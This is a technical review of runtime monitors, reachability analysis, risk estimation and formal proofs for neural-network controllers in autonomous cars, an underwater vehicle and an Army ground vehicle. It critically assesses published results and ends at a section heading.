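A monitor is well *calibrated* if, whenever it outputs 80 percent, the assumption holds in about 80 percent of cases. The raw outputs are often poorly calibrated, so the team corrects each monitor with a curve fitted to recorded runs. Both assumptions have to hold, so the simplest way to combine the two confidences is to multiply them. Confidences of 90 and 10 percent give 9 percent, whereas an equally weighted average would give a misleading 50 percent.

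Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result can be from the true chance of safety:

average calibration error ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

Here e₃ is the combined monitor's error in predicting whether the assumptions hold. The other two terms are upper limits on how often the vehicle is safe even though its behavior falls outside the model (e₁) or the assumptions (e₂). They don't affect the limit on overconfidence, because the proof guarantees safety when the assumptions hold, and safe behavior outside them only makes the estimate too pessimistic.

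### Calibration on the underwater vehicle

The team tested the monitors on 194 runs in a detailed simulator. The vehicle started each run heading toward the pipe and had to turn away sharply. In each run, a fin had a 33 percent chance of jamming, which limited how fast the vehicle could turn. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6 percent of the time, so a failed assumption was a good warning of danger.

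The table shows how well each method predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into tuning and testing halves. "Largest overestimate" is the most a method overstated the chance of safety in any of ten confidence bands. "Ranking" is how often the method gave a safe moment a higher value than an unsafe one.

| Method | Average calibration error (points) | Largest overestimate (points) | Ranking |
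|---|---|---|---|
| Region monitor alone | 11 | 32 | 80% |
| Model monitor alone | 24 | 32 | 66% |
| Weighted average | 19 | 42 | 81% |
| Product | 11 | 18 | 82% |
| Product, squared | 24 | −4 | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 14 | 83% |
| Bayesian estimate | 14 | 22 | 92% |

Ruchkin and colleagues report that combinations outperform single monitors. They do in the ranking, but only logistic regression clearly beats the region monitor in average calibration error. The product's main benefit is that it is less overconfident. Even so, an overestimate of 18 points could mean reporting a 90 percent chance of safety when the true chance is 72 percent. Penalizing overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed the product's overestimates but raised its average error to 31 points. A vehicle relying on that estimate would abandon many missions it could have finished safely.

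Unlike logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate, the product doesn't need recordings of both monitors from the same runs, so separate teams can build and calibrate their monitors independently. Its error bounds rely on some simplifications. One is that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known, which was approximately true in these tests.

### Repeating the analysis while driving

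In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Vanderbilt researchers Musau, Hamilton and colleagues ran reachability analysis on the vehicle itself, also an F1/10 car. Their software takes the network's latest command, assumes the car will hold it for the next second, and calculates everywhere the car could go, without analyzing the network.

The car issues a command every 50 milliseconds, and the check has 25 milliseconds to run. It uses boxes to enclose the positions the car could reach over the next second, at first in steps of a tenth of a second. If time remains, it halves the steps and recomputes the boxes, which then fit more tightly. If the boxes touch a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a simpler controller that steers for the widest gap takes over. It stays in control until the network's commands have passed the check 30 times, which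 takes at least 1.5 seconds.

Because the check evaluates only commands, it works for networks far too large for Verisig to analyze. Musau and colleagues tested several controllers, including DAVE-2, the camera network that Vanderbilt also adapted for its pipeline follower. Without the fallback, the vehicle crashed many times under DAVE-2's control at speeds above 0.5 meters per second, even on an empty track.

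Alarms predicted crashes poorly. A controller that followed the middle of the track generally had the largest share of commands rated safe, yet it crashed the most when there were obstacles. The gap-following controller had relatively few commands rated safe and crashed the least. It often steers close to walls, and a command that would drive the vehicle into a wall if held for a full second may do no harm if the controller replaces it 50 milliseconds later.

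Musau and colleagues promise "provable guarantees of safety", but the guarantees cover only the prediction. They chose not to verify the backup controller, so there is no proof that it will avoid the wall after the alarm. Braking while holding the previous steering angle might be easier to justify. In their model, the steering angle alone determines the curve the car follows, so among stationary obstacles the car would stop on a path that had already passed the check. The guarantees also depend on the software meeting its deadlines, and on ordinary Linux it occasionally risked missing one.

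### The size of today's closed-loop problems

Developers of closed-loop tools compare them each year on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which tested four tools on 12 problems. The previous year's round, covered in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), used the same problems. NNV and Verisig entered earlier rounds but not the 2026 round.

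The networks in the benchmark problems are still small. A cruise-control problem has five layers of 20 neurons and a 5-second horizon. An aircraft-avoidance problem has nine networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. A steering problem has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and a 10-second horizon. The benchmarks have not moved far beyond the racing-car networks of 2019, which had up to 256 hidden neurons. The organizers choose problems that several tools can attempt, so an individual tool may be able to handle harder ones.

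In all 12 problems, the network receives the vehicle's state directly, so none requires a sensor model like the one that took up so much of Verisig's time on the racing car, let alone a model of camera images. For at least one current tool, calculating the vehicle's motion also remains slower than analyzing the network. CROWN-Reach can bound the outputs of very large networks on graphics processors, according to its developers, but it still uses Flow* on ordinary processors to calculate the vehicle's motion.

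Verification tools have advanced further on isolated networks than on closed loops, and a separate competition tests them on isolated networks. NNV took part in 2025 with methods for image-processing and recurrent networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds video, graph networks and errors in a network's own weights to the list. For the largest networks and inputs, NNV's developers offer a method with only probabilistic guarantees. It is based on conformal prediction, the family of statistical methods also used in Vanderbilt's image monitor. Sasaki and colleagues say that reasoning about networks inside physical systems "remains a key challenge".

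## Recomputing an underwater vehicle's risk during a mission

A monitor can warn an operator that one of a proof's assumptions has failed, but the operator still doesn't know how dangerous it is to continue. Vanderbilt University's ReSonAte (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems) estimates an accident rate and recalculates it throughout a mission. In a driving simulator, its estimates rose and fell with the number of collisions. For the BlueROV2, the small underwater vehicle in Vanderbilt's simulations, the developers published one example run and no comparison with actual collisions.

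### Threats, barriers and consequences

ReSonAte uses bow-tie diagrams, as Denney and Pai did for taxiing. In these diagrams, threats lead past *prevention barriers* to a *top event*, the moment when the vehicle loses control of a hazard, and then past *recovery barriers* to consequences. Safety analysts also draw them for autonomous shipping, as in *Assessment of Resilience in a Maritime Autonomous Transport System*.

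*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a self-driving car as an example. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The prevention barrier against both is the neural network that drives the car from camera images and should slow it down in time. If it doesn't, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, which is the top event. The recovery barrier is radar-based automatic emergency braking. If that also fails, the consequence is a collision.

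Paths in these diagrams may join or split only at the top event. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it leaves out accidents in which several faults interact. Hartsell and colleagues argue that simple chains are enough for many common hazards.

Denney and Pai gave each barrier a single probability of working and revised it between missions. In ReSonAte, that probability depends on the current state, which consists of component faults, environmental conditions such as rain, and monitor outputs. A threat's frequency can also depend on the state.

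### From threats to an accident rate

For a single threat, the calculation is

accident rate = threat rate × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each barrier works under current conditions. Suppose an obstacle appears in an underwater vehicle's path twice an hour. Obstacle avoidance works 90 percent of the time, and an emergency stop works 80 percent of the time. The vehicle then has 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions an hour, or one every 25 hours. If a damaged thruster reduces the success of obstacle avoidance to 60 percent, the rate becomes 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, or one about every 6 hours. The barrier now fails four times as often, so the vehicle has four times as many collisions.

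When there are several threats, the software adds their contributions at the top event. It can also convert a collision rate λ into the chance of at least one collision within time t, which is 1 − e^(−λt). For a two-hour mission, the damaged thruster raises that chance from about 8 to 27 percent.

When the current conditions are unknown, the software averages over the possible ones. The published formula averages the rate of top events and the failure rate of the recovery barriers separately, then multiplies the two averages. This understates the risk if the same conditions weaken both kinds of barrier. Suppose a prevention barrier and a recovery barrier each fail 10 percent of the time in clear water and 50 percent in murky water, and both kinds of water are equally likely. Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, but threats get past both barriers in (0.01 + 0.25) / 2, or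 13 percent, of cases. The experiments avoid this problem because ReSonAte gets the conditions from the simulator.

### Estimating the barriers from simulation

To measure one barrier, the team simulated scenes in which only one threat could occur. For the network's response to vehicles ahead, it ran 300 scenes and let the other conditions vary. If the barrier fails in k of the n scenes with a given condition, its estimated chance of success is

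1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is *Laplace's rule of succession*, which prevents a small sample from giving an estimate of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

Blur in the right camera reduced the network's estimated success from 44 to 27 percent, but covering the left or right camera changed it by less than one percentage point. The published values are consistent with only 35 or 36 scenes for each camera fault, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Only the effect of blur in the right camera is large enough to distinguish from chance, and just barely.

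The estimated success rate of emergency braking was 83 percent in light rain and about 70 percent in moderate rain. It fell to 4 percent once rain passed 60 percent of the simulator's maximum, because rain adds noise to the simulated radar. Passing that point more than triples the estimated collision rate, even if the cameras work as well as before. The estimated success rate rose slightly, to 6 percent, once rain passed 80 percent of the maximum, probably because of sample size. Laplace's rule gives 4 percent if emergency braking failed in all of 22 scenes and 6 percent if it failed in all of 16.

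ReSonAte combines these estimates so that the team doesn't have to simulate every combination of conditions. It multiplies the chances of success under each condition, then divides by the overall chance of success once for every condition after the first. Suppose a barrier works 80 percent of the time overall, 60 percent in rain and 70 percent with a blurred camera. With both, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.8, or 52.5 percent. This assumes that the conditions are independent. Two favorable conditions with 95 percent success each would give 113 percent, which is impossible and shows that the assumption can fail.

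### What an alarm adds to the risk

The network's estimated success depends on seven monitor outputs. Six are yes-or-no outputs from a blur detector and an occlusion detector for each of the three cameras. The seventh comes from a conformal monitor similar to those in Vanderbilt's toolchain, and the team fitted an S-shaped curve to relate its output to the network's success.

This partly solves the problem that an alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger. The simulations show how often the network fails at each level of the monitor's output, so an alarm that rarely accompanies a failure hardly changes the estimated risk. The team also based the estimates on the detectors' outputs rather than the true amount of blur, so they allow for the detectors' usual mistakes, at least those that occur in the simulator.

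### Estimated and observed collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on 46 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, for a total of 608 one-minute runs. They varied the clouds, rain and puddles, and in some scenes brightened, blurred or partly covered the camera images. They had also used a few of their generated scenes to estimate the probabilities, so the test may not have been entirely independent. For six scenes, they published averages over 20 runs each:

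| Scene, from mildest to most adverse | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

With so few runs per scene, chance could explain every difference between the two columns. The agreement between them is good evidence that ReSonAte can distinguish a mild scene from a dangerous one.

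Across all 608 runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. ReSonAte's changing estimate fit the results clearly better than this constant rate, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The comparison was demanding because nobody could have known the true average in advance. But the changing estimate made each run's outcome only about 5 percent more probable on average, since whether the car crashes in a particular minute is largely a matter of chance.

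Hartsell and colleagues note that ReSonAte overestimates the risk when its estimate is above one collision a minute. For estimates up to that level, their fitted line is

observed rate = 0.848 × estimated rate + 0.159.

According to this line, an estimate of 0.3 corresponds to about 0.41 actual collisions a minute, so low estimates tend to be too low. These underestimates are more worrying than the overestimates, because a vehicle would continue its mission when the estimate is low.

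Calculating the risk takes 0.3 milliseconds, but running the monitors that supply its inputs increased each control cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds on a desktop computer with four graphics processors. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3 meters during the longer cycle. The team also smoothed the estimate over its last 20 values, which span more than 4 seconds at one value per cycle. In one published run, the car crashed 11 seconds after the team brightened the camera images, so a warning could have come in time, but a pedestrian stepping into the road would leave much less time.

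### The BlueROV2 run

The BlueROV2 had to follow a pipeline past stationary obstacles. In its bow-tie diagram, the threat is an obstacle closer than 30 meters, the top event is an obstacle closer than 5 meters, and the consequence is a collision. The team estimated the probabilities from 350 simulated scenarios. The obstacles were cubes 0.5 to 10 meters wide, placed 5 to 30 meters away, and the team randomly damaged one thruster.

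In the published run, that thruster's efficiency fell to 60 percent after 45 seconds, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25 percent. The vehicle then adjusted its other thrusters to compensate, and the estimate fell to 15 percent. The estimate moved in the right direction both times, but one run isn't enough to tell whether 25 percent was accurate. Hartsell and colleagues wrote that they were still validating the estimates on larger sets of simulations.

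A later set of slides, Sigdel's *Tools for Assured Autonomy*, describes adding ReSonAte to the ALC toolchain to analyze recordings of BlueROV2 simulations. The slides report no collision counts either. The simulations include moving obstacles, so the probabilities the team estimated from stationary obstacles may not apply.

### Changing the plan

Engineers set a maximum acceptable rate for each class of severity. If ReSonAte's estimate exceeds that rate, the assurance case's claim that the remaining risk is acceptable no longer holds. The vehicle can then carry out a contingency plan. Hartsell and colleagues suggest stopping the car or bringing the underwater vehicle to the surface.

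Such a rule fits naturally in the BlueROV2's behavior tree, which already chooses between the mission and the emergency actions. Stojcsics and colleagues explain that the tree copies incoming messages, such as the battery level, into a shared table called a *blackboard*. It compares each value with a preset limit and sets a flag when the value crosses the limit.

Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV failsafe scenarios* (2021) shows how the tree works in a simulation. The vehicle starts with its battery at 30 percent, steers around an obstacle, and heads home when it reaches its 100-meter distance limit. On the way back, the charge drops to 15 percent and the low-battery action takes over. The vehicle rises to the surface in a spiral, still avoiding obstacles.

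ReSonAte already sends its collision estimate as a message over the vehicle's software network, so engineers could add it to the blackboard and set a limit for it. The tool's entry on the program's software portal, Vanderbilt University's *ReSonAte*, recommends using the estimate for high-level decisions of this kind. But the published behavior tree doesn't check the estimate against a limit, and Hartsell and colleagues list the triggering of contingency plans as future work.

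The BlueROV2 software does change its plan in response to a different measure of risk. According to Vanderbilt University, reachability analysis runs throughout the simulation and checks whether the commanded heading leads to an obstacle or a forbidden zone. If it does, the vehicle stops and goes straight up. The software also combines these results into a longer-term score, which can make the vehicle skip a waypoint or return home.

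A limit on ReSonAte's risk estimate that triggers surfacing would be hard to set. In the published run, a limit of 20 percent would have sent the vehicle to the surface shortly before the thruster adjustment brought the estimate down to 15 percent. The tree could wait for the estimate to stay high for several seconds, but that would delay the vehicle's response to a real danger. The estimate also covers only the current plan. Surfacing beneath a ship may be more dangerous than continuing with a weak thruster, and the software can compare the two only if engineers also draw a bow-tie diagram for surfacing.

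### Missing threats, shared failures and simulated water

The estimate includes only the threats that someone has listed. The BlueROV2 diagram covers collisions with stationary obstacles, so a fishing net drifting toward the vehicle would not change the estimate. A low estimate means only that the listed threats are under control, though an operator might take it to cover every threat.

Even after the software has allowed for current conditions, multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities also underestimates the risk if the barriers tend to fail together, as in the taxiing diagrams. The BlueROV2's obstacle avoidance and the failsafe that abandons a mission near an obstacle both depend on detecting the obstacle, so both fail if the sonar misses it. In the worked example, if the emergency stop failed every time obstacle avoidance did, the vehicle would have 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 collisions an hour,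 five times the estimate. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal that they fail together.

Every probability also comes from a simulator. Stojcsics and colleagues add uniform noise to the simulated sonar to imitate real readings, but echoes in a real harbor may produce errors that follow a pattern. If obstacle avoidance works 80 percent of the time at sea instead of 90, the true collision rate is double the estimate, and the vehicle cannot detect the error. The team also plans to update the probabilities from operational data, but this would help only after enough close calls to estimate them reliably.

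Random simulation worked for these prototypes because they had so many accidents. A good vehicle might get through 300 scenes without a failure, and Laplace's rule would then give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 302 for the barrier, whether the true rate was one in a thousand or one in a million. Hartsell and colleagues propose a guided search for rare failures. They would then have to correct their estimates, because the search is designed to produce failures more often than they occur in operation.

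Some later software adapts to conditions at run time without calculating an accident rate. *ROSA* (2025) presents a system for self-adapting robots and uses an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline as its example. The vehicle activates a recovery function if a thruster fails, and changes its search altitude if visibility changes while it is looking for the pipeline. Neither response needs a collision probability, which a poor simulation could distort. A single measure of overall risk is more useful when a weak thruster, murky water and a nearby obstacle are each tolerable alone but may be too dangerous together.

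## Proofs and monitors on an Army ground vehicle

HRL Laboratories and the Army worked with the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle that had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. HRL trained a neural network to steer it and used another learned component to pick out the ground in lidar data. HRL proved mathematical statements about both tasks. The steering proof holds for any length of time, unlike the proofs for the racing car, which cover 7 seconds. But it assumes a simplified vehicle that can change direction instantly, and the run-time check that HRL derived from it worked only in simulation.

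### The demonstration

The MRZR could already drive itself. The Army's software planned a path as a series of waypoints, and a conventional controller steered the vehicle along them. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, a paper by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues from HRL and Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the controller didn't always follow complex paths accurately and usually drove slowly, and that users found it "somewhat robotic". HRL wanted a neural network that would drive faster while staying closer to the path.

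According to DARPA, HRL began Phase 1 by using its tools to find situations in which a learned component might behave unexpectedly. The researchers reproduced these situations in a simulator and confirmed that they led to unsafe behavior. They then installed the tools and the learned components on the MRZR for the physical test. During the test, the lidar component separated ground from everything else, which let the vehicle identify obstacles. DARPA reports "significant performance improvements over a baseline system" but doesn't give measurements or the number of runs.

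### What "verified" meant for the lidar network

DARPA also describes the lidar component as "verified to satisfy mathematical correctness properties" but does not list them. HRL's later publications give examples of such properties.

*Neural Network Architecture For Small Lidar Processing Networks For Slope Estimation* (Serrano, Warren and Nogin, 2021), a patent application that credits the same government contract, describes a network that processes one small patch of lidar points at a time, consisting of a central point and its nearest neighbors. The network estimates the *surface normal*, the direction perpendicular to the surface at the central point. The angle between the normal and the vertical is the slope, which is 0 degrees on level ground and 90 degrees on a wall. Earlier lidar networks had between 1 and 15 million parameters, too many for verification tools to handle readily,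 so HRL designed a smaller one.

Geometry provides the specification that the camera networks lacked. If every point in a patch lies on a plane tilted by 10 degrees, the right answer is 10 degrees. An engineer could require the network to answer between 5 and 15 degrees for every patch whose points lie within 2 centimeters of such a plane (these figures are invented). A verifier can either prove that the network meets this requirement for all of the infinitely many such patches or produce one that violates it. HRL filed a companion application in March 2020 for an automatic procedure that does this. In *Assured Point Cloud Perception*, Serrano, Nogin and Warren (2023) present proofs of this kind, which cover continuous sets of patches instead of a list of test cases.

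This is an achievement for a network that processes sensor data, but it is much narrower than a proof that the vehicle detects obstacles. The top of a wooden crate is level, so even a correct slope estimate makes it look like ground. In tall grass, the lidar points may not lie near any plane, and a proof about nearly flat patches wouldn't apply. A network also can't estimate the slope of a surface that returns no lidar points.

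### How KeYmaera X proves a claim about motion

For the steering task, the team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, which is software that accepts a claim only if every step of the proof follows from fixed logical rules. A core of about 2,000 lines of code enforces those rules, and other researchers have formally verified that core.

The user describes the vehicle as a *hybrid program*, which mixes a controller's decisions with differential equations for the motion that follows. It has only a few kinds of statement:

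| Statement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | Give x a particular value | Set the acceleration to full braking |
| x := * | Give x any value at all | Put an obstacle anywhere |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true | Check that the obstacle is far enough away |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | Let x change continuously while Q stays true | Drive for at most a tenth of a second |
| α; β | Do α, then β | Decide, then drive |
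| α ∪ β | Do either α or β | Accelerate or brake |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times | Keep deciding and driving |

A safety claim then has the form

A → [α]P,

which means that if A is true at the start, P is true after every possible run of the program α. Because the program can leave choices open, one proof covers every controller that stays within those choices, including a neural network.

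A loop can run forever, so the prover can't check its runs one at a time. The proof instead needs an *invariant*, a condition that guarantees safety, is true at the start, and stays true through each pass of the loop. The prover handles the differential equations similarly, using the rates of change without having to solve the equations. Finding a suitable invariant can take a lot of human work.

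### The stopping rule

The standard example is a robot that must not hit a stationary obstacle. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proved a rule for avoiding such a collision, using KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, a year before DARPA announced its program.

In their model, the robot may always brake, and it may stay put once it has stopped. It may accelerate only if its distance d from the nearest obstacle satisfies

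d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is its speed, b its braking, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. The second allows for a decision to accelerate that the robot can't revise until the next cycle.

For example, the robot could be traveling at 5 meters per second, with braking of 2.5 meters per second squared, acceleration of 1 meter per second squared and a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. The first term is then 25/5 = 5 meters, and the second is 1.4 × (0.005 + 0.5) = 0.707 meters. The robot may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 5.7 meters away.

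The invariant is that d always exceeds v²/2b, so the robot has room to stop. Suppose it accelerates when the obstacle is just over 5.707 meters away. After 0.1 seconds it has covered 0.505 meters and reached 5.1 meters per second, so it needs 5.1²/5 = 5.202 meters to stop. It has just over 5.202 meters left, so the invariant is still true. Braking also preserves the invariant, because the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

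The proof treats v, b, A and ε as symbols, so engineers can insert other values without proving anything again:

| Situation | Distance needed before accelerating |
|---|---|
| Values above | 5.7 m |
| Braking only half as strong | 10.9 m |
| Speed of 10 m/s | 21.4 m |
| Obstacle that may approach at up to 1.5 m/s | 8.9 m |

The last row uses a second rule from the same paper, which adds the distance a moving obstacle can cover before the robot stops. This rule guarantees *passive safety*, meaning the robot is never moving when a collision happens. A person can still walk into it after it has stopped. A stricter version also requires the robot to leave an obstacle enough room to brake.

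To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance as the larger of the two offsets along the map's axes. An obstacle 5 meters east and 5 meters north is 7.1 meters away, but the rule treats it as 5 meters away and forbids acceleration. As a result, the robot sometimes brakes unnecessarily, but it never brakes too late if the model is right.

### The proof for the MRZR's steering

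In HRL's proof for the MRZR, Kopylov and colleagues set out to show that the vehicle can follow a planned path within an error margin. The proof does not cover obstacles, because other software is responsible for planning a safe path. Each waypoint specifies a location, heading, speed limit and tolerance. The difficulty is that a vehicle with a limited turning circle may get too close to a waypoint to line up with it.

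The researchers first described the vehicle by its position and velocity, which produced formulas so large that a computer algebra program took hours even to try to simplify them. They then described the vehicle by its two turning points, the centers of the tightest circles it can drive to the left and to the right. If the tightest turn has a radius of 5 meters, these points lie 5 meters to either side of the vehicle. The waypoint has two matching points, and the vehicle has arrived when each turning point is close enough to its matching point.

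This test checks both position and heading. With a tolerance of 0.34 meters for each turning point, the vehicle can be at most 0.34 meters from the waypoint and about 4 degrees off the required heading. HRL also used the test to define the reward for training the steering network. The reward decreased in proportion to the combined distance of the turning points from their targets, and it also decreased when the vehicle exceeded the speed limit.

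The team defined a region of safe states, from which the vehicle can still line up with the waypoint. They proved that a vehicle in a safe state that takes a safe action stays in a safe state, and that every safe state either counts as arrival or offers at least one safe action. A vehicle that starts in a safe state and takes only safe actions therefore always has another one available until it arrives. These theorems don't prove that it will arrive, because a vehicle that stops halfway also stays in a safe state.

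The second theorem also guarantees only that the action is safe for some time, which may be very short. The model allows this because its controller can act at any moment. With a real controller that acts ten times a second, the only safe action might stop being safe after a hundredth of a second.

The proof took several months of work and was, to the team's knowledge, the largest safety proof completed in KeYmaera X. However, it models the vehicle as a point that moves on flat ground and can steer instantly.

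### From simulation to the real vehicle

HRL first trained the steering network in a simple simulator, where it reached more than 99 percent of randomly chosen waypoints that met the definition of feasible. It did worse on the MRZR, which responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated vehicle. The planner also kept setting waypoints outside the safe region, partly because the first definition of that region was too strict. The team relaxed the definition, proved the theorems again, and retrained the network in a more detailed simulator calibrated to the MRZR.

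The Army's evaluators preferred the new network to the old controller. They reported that it stayed closer to the path, drove more consistently, and left the planner stuck less often. They also compared it to a student driver and said it sometimes accelerated too hard and didn't feel sufficiently in control at high speed. Kopylov and colleagues call these reports anecdotal and report no measurements of path error from the real vehicle.

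### Turning the proof into a run-time check

ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, checks during operation whether the vehicle still behaves like the model in the proof. To do this, it turns the model into a formula that software can evaluate. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that the formula tests whether some run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. If one does, and the starting conditions were met, the proof has already shown that the new state is safe.

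Suppose the vehicle is moving at 5 meters per second, 5.5 meters from an obstacle, and the learned controller commands it to accelerate. The stopping rule requires at least 5.7 meters, so the check rejects the command and the vehicle brakes. The controller's mistakes don't invalidate the proof, however frequent they are, as in other forms of run-time assurance. A second check compares the vehicle's motion with the model. After braking for 0.1 seconds, the vehicle should have slowed from 5 to 4.75 meters per second. If it has slowed only to 4.9, the check fails because the brakes are delivering 1 meter per second squared instead of 2.5.

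*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these monitors to those in the Simplex architecture. Unlike Simplex, ModelPlex derives its monitors from the verified model and proves them correct, and its monitors check the vehicle's physics as well as its commands. DARPA's plan had called for monitors generated automatically from the design, as these are.

An alarm that the vehicle's physics no longer match the model can still come too late. In the braking example, if the obstacle was 5.1 meters away when braking began, 4.6 meters remain when the check fails, and the weak brakes need 12 meters to stop the vehicle. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) guarantees detection at the earliest possible moment, and recovery if the fallback could have taken over when the violation began. But the recovery guarantee applies only "in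 the model", which assumes that the brakes work.

For the MRZR, HRL generated a ModelPlex check from the steering proof and tested it successfully in the simple simulator. The check was "not yet applicable" to the vehicle itself because the MRZR doesn't steer instantly. A strict check would probably have failed whenever the wheels were still turning toward the commanded angle. DARPA's account of Phase 1 mentions a monitor that measures how far the vehicle deviates from its mathematical model, but measuring a deviation doesn't extend the proof to cover it. The steering proof therefore didn't apply to the vehicle while the network that impressed the Army's evaluators was driving it.

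*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) took the method further, but tested it only in simulation, not on a physical vehicle. The researchers modeled a vehicle that accelerates and follows arcs and straight lines within a tolerance. They proved that it stays on the path and reaches its goal, but not that it arrives with a particular heading. They then generated a monitor and proved it correct down to the machine code. The team overlapped with HRL's, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists the paper, but the listing doesn't establish that DARPA paid for the work. The portal also offers a tool that combines ModelPlex with reachability analysis to supervise a learned path follower and recover from unsafe commands.

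Kopylov and colleagues hoped to prove similar theorems for a vehicle with several wheels, friction, delayed controls and uneven ground. They doubted this was feasible with their existing approach, in which people find the invariants and rearrange the formulas by hand. They planned to have neural networks suggest parts of the proof, which KeYmaera X would presumably still have to check.

### Hills, sensor errors and unseen obstacles

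Flat ground is a strong assumption for an off-road vehicle. On a 10-degree downhill slope, gravity reduces braking deceleration by about 1.7 meters per second squared. A vehicle that brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared on level ground would brake at only 0.8 on the slope, and its stopping distance from 5 meters per second would increase from 5 meters to 15.6 meters. Engineers could use the lidar network's slope estimate to adjust b in the stopping rule, but the rule would then depend on the accuracy of that estimate. Mud and loose gravel also reduce braking, and lidar doesn't measure grip.

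Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions of their rules that allow for sensor error up to a stated bound. If the measured distance may be wrong by half a meter, the vehicle in the example has to measure at least 6.2 meters to the obstacle before it accelerates. If the error is actually 1 meter, a reading of 6.3 meters can mean a true distance of 5.3. The vehicle then accelerates when it shouldn't and hits the obstacle at about 1.4 meters per second.

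Sensor error also makes weak brakes harder to detect. Over one control cycle, the difference in speed between braking with good brakes and with the weak ones in the ModelPlex example is only 0.15 meters per second. If each speed reading may be off by 0.1 meters per second, the errors in two readings can hide that difference. The monitor may need three cycles to confirm that the brakes are weak, during which the vehicle travels almost 1.5 meters.

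An obstacle that the lidar misses is worse, because neither the rule nor the monitor can respond to it. The rule takes the obstacle's position as given. If software classifies a fallen log as ground, the controller receives no position for it, and the vehicle may accelerate toward it. Every ModelPlex check would pass until impact, because the vehicle's speed and position would still match the model.

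## Keeping assurance valid when a component goes on learning

The neural network that steered the Army's MRZR did worse on the vehicle than in simulation, so HRL retrained it. Retraining can fix a fault, but it also produces a different network, so tests and proofs of the old one may not apply. The problem is harder if a network goes on learning while the vehicle moves. DARPA told bidders in 2017 that existing assurance methods applied only to systems that don't learn. When DARPA announced the program, it also said it wanted to improve how computing systems "learn and evolve" to cope with their surroundings.

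### What changed in the demonstrations

The demonstrations mostly avoided this problem. The published accounts describe networks that engineers trained in advance. None mentions a network whose *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, changed while a vehicle was operating.

| Demonstration | Neural network | What the software updated during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, Berkeley | Retrained offline on new simulated images | – |
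| Taxiing, Collins | Fixed, with deliberately incomplete training data | Position estimates and speed commands |
| Taxiing, SGT | Fixed | Probability of being near the centerline |
| Collision avoidance, Boeing and Collins | Fixed after reinforcement learning | Choice of flight plan |
| Underwater vehicle, Vanderbilt | Fixed after training | Risk estimate and thruster commands |
| Racing car, Pennsylvania | Fixed after reinforcement learning | – |
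| MRZR, HRL | Retrained offline in a more detailed simulator | – |

The updates in the last column respond to a new situation without changing the network. For example, Vanderbilt's underwater vehicle could compensate for a damaged thruster using a diagnosis network trained beforehand. The program's early plans went further, with a sketch of a ship that would learn the dynamics of its own hull. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists a method for "on-the-fly control of systems with unknown dynamics" but doesn't connect it to any of the program's vehicles.

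### Which evidence expires

If only the surroundings change, the network still gives the same output for the same input, so Marabou's proofs about Boeing's avoidance network would remain true in any weather. The change does invalidate evidence that depends on the conditions, such as a failure rate measured in daylight or an alarm threshold tuned in clear water. That evidence often becomes valid again when the old conditions return.

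When engineers retrain a network between missions, every result that depends on its weights becomes invalid, even if the road and weather stay the same. This includes closed-loop proofs, test results and the calibration of some monitors. For example, SGT's Gaussian process relies on the taxiing network's features, so its predictions would change if that network were replaced. The old evidence becomes valid again only if engineers reinstall the old network, but they have time to collect new evidence before the next mission.

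A network that updates during a mission leaves no such time. If the racing car's network had updated once a minute, it would have changed at least 60 times before Verisig finished analyzing an average piece of the starting range. Testing becomes harder too. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems to the Systems Engineering Lifecycle* that engineers can treat a network as deterministic if it isn't learning. A network that keeps learning may later produce a different output for the same input, so engineers can't reliably reproduce a failure unless they saved the weights that caused it. During a mission, design-time evidence stays valid only if it holds for any weights.

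### A fixed guard around a changing network

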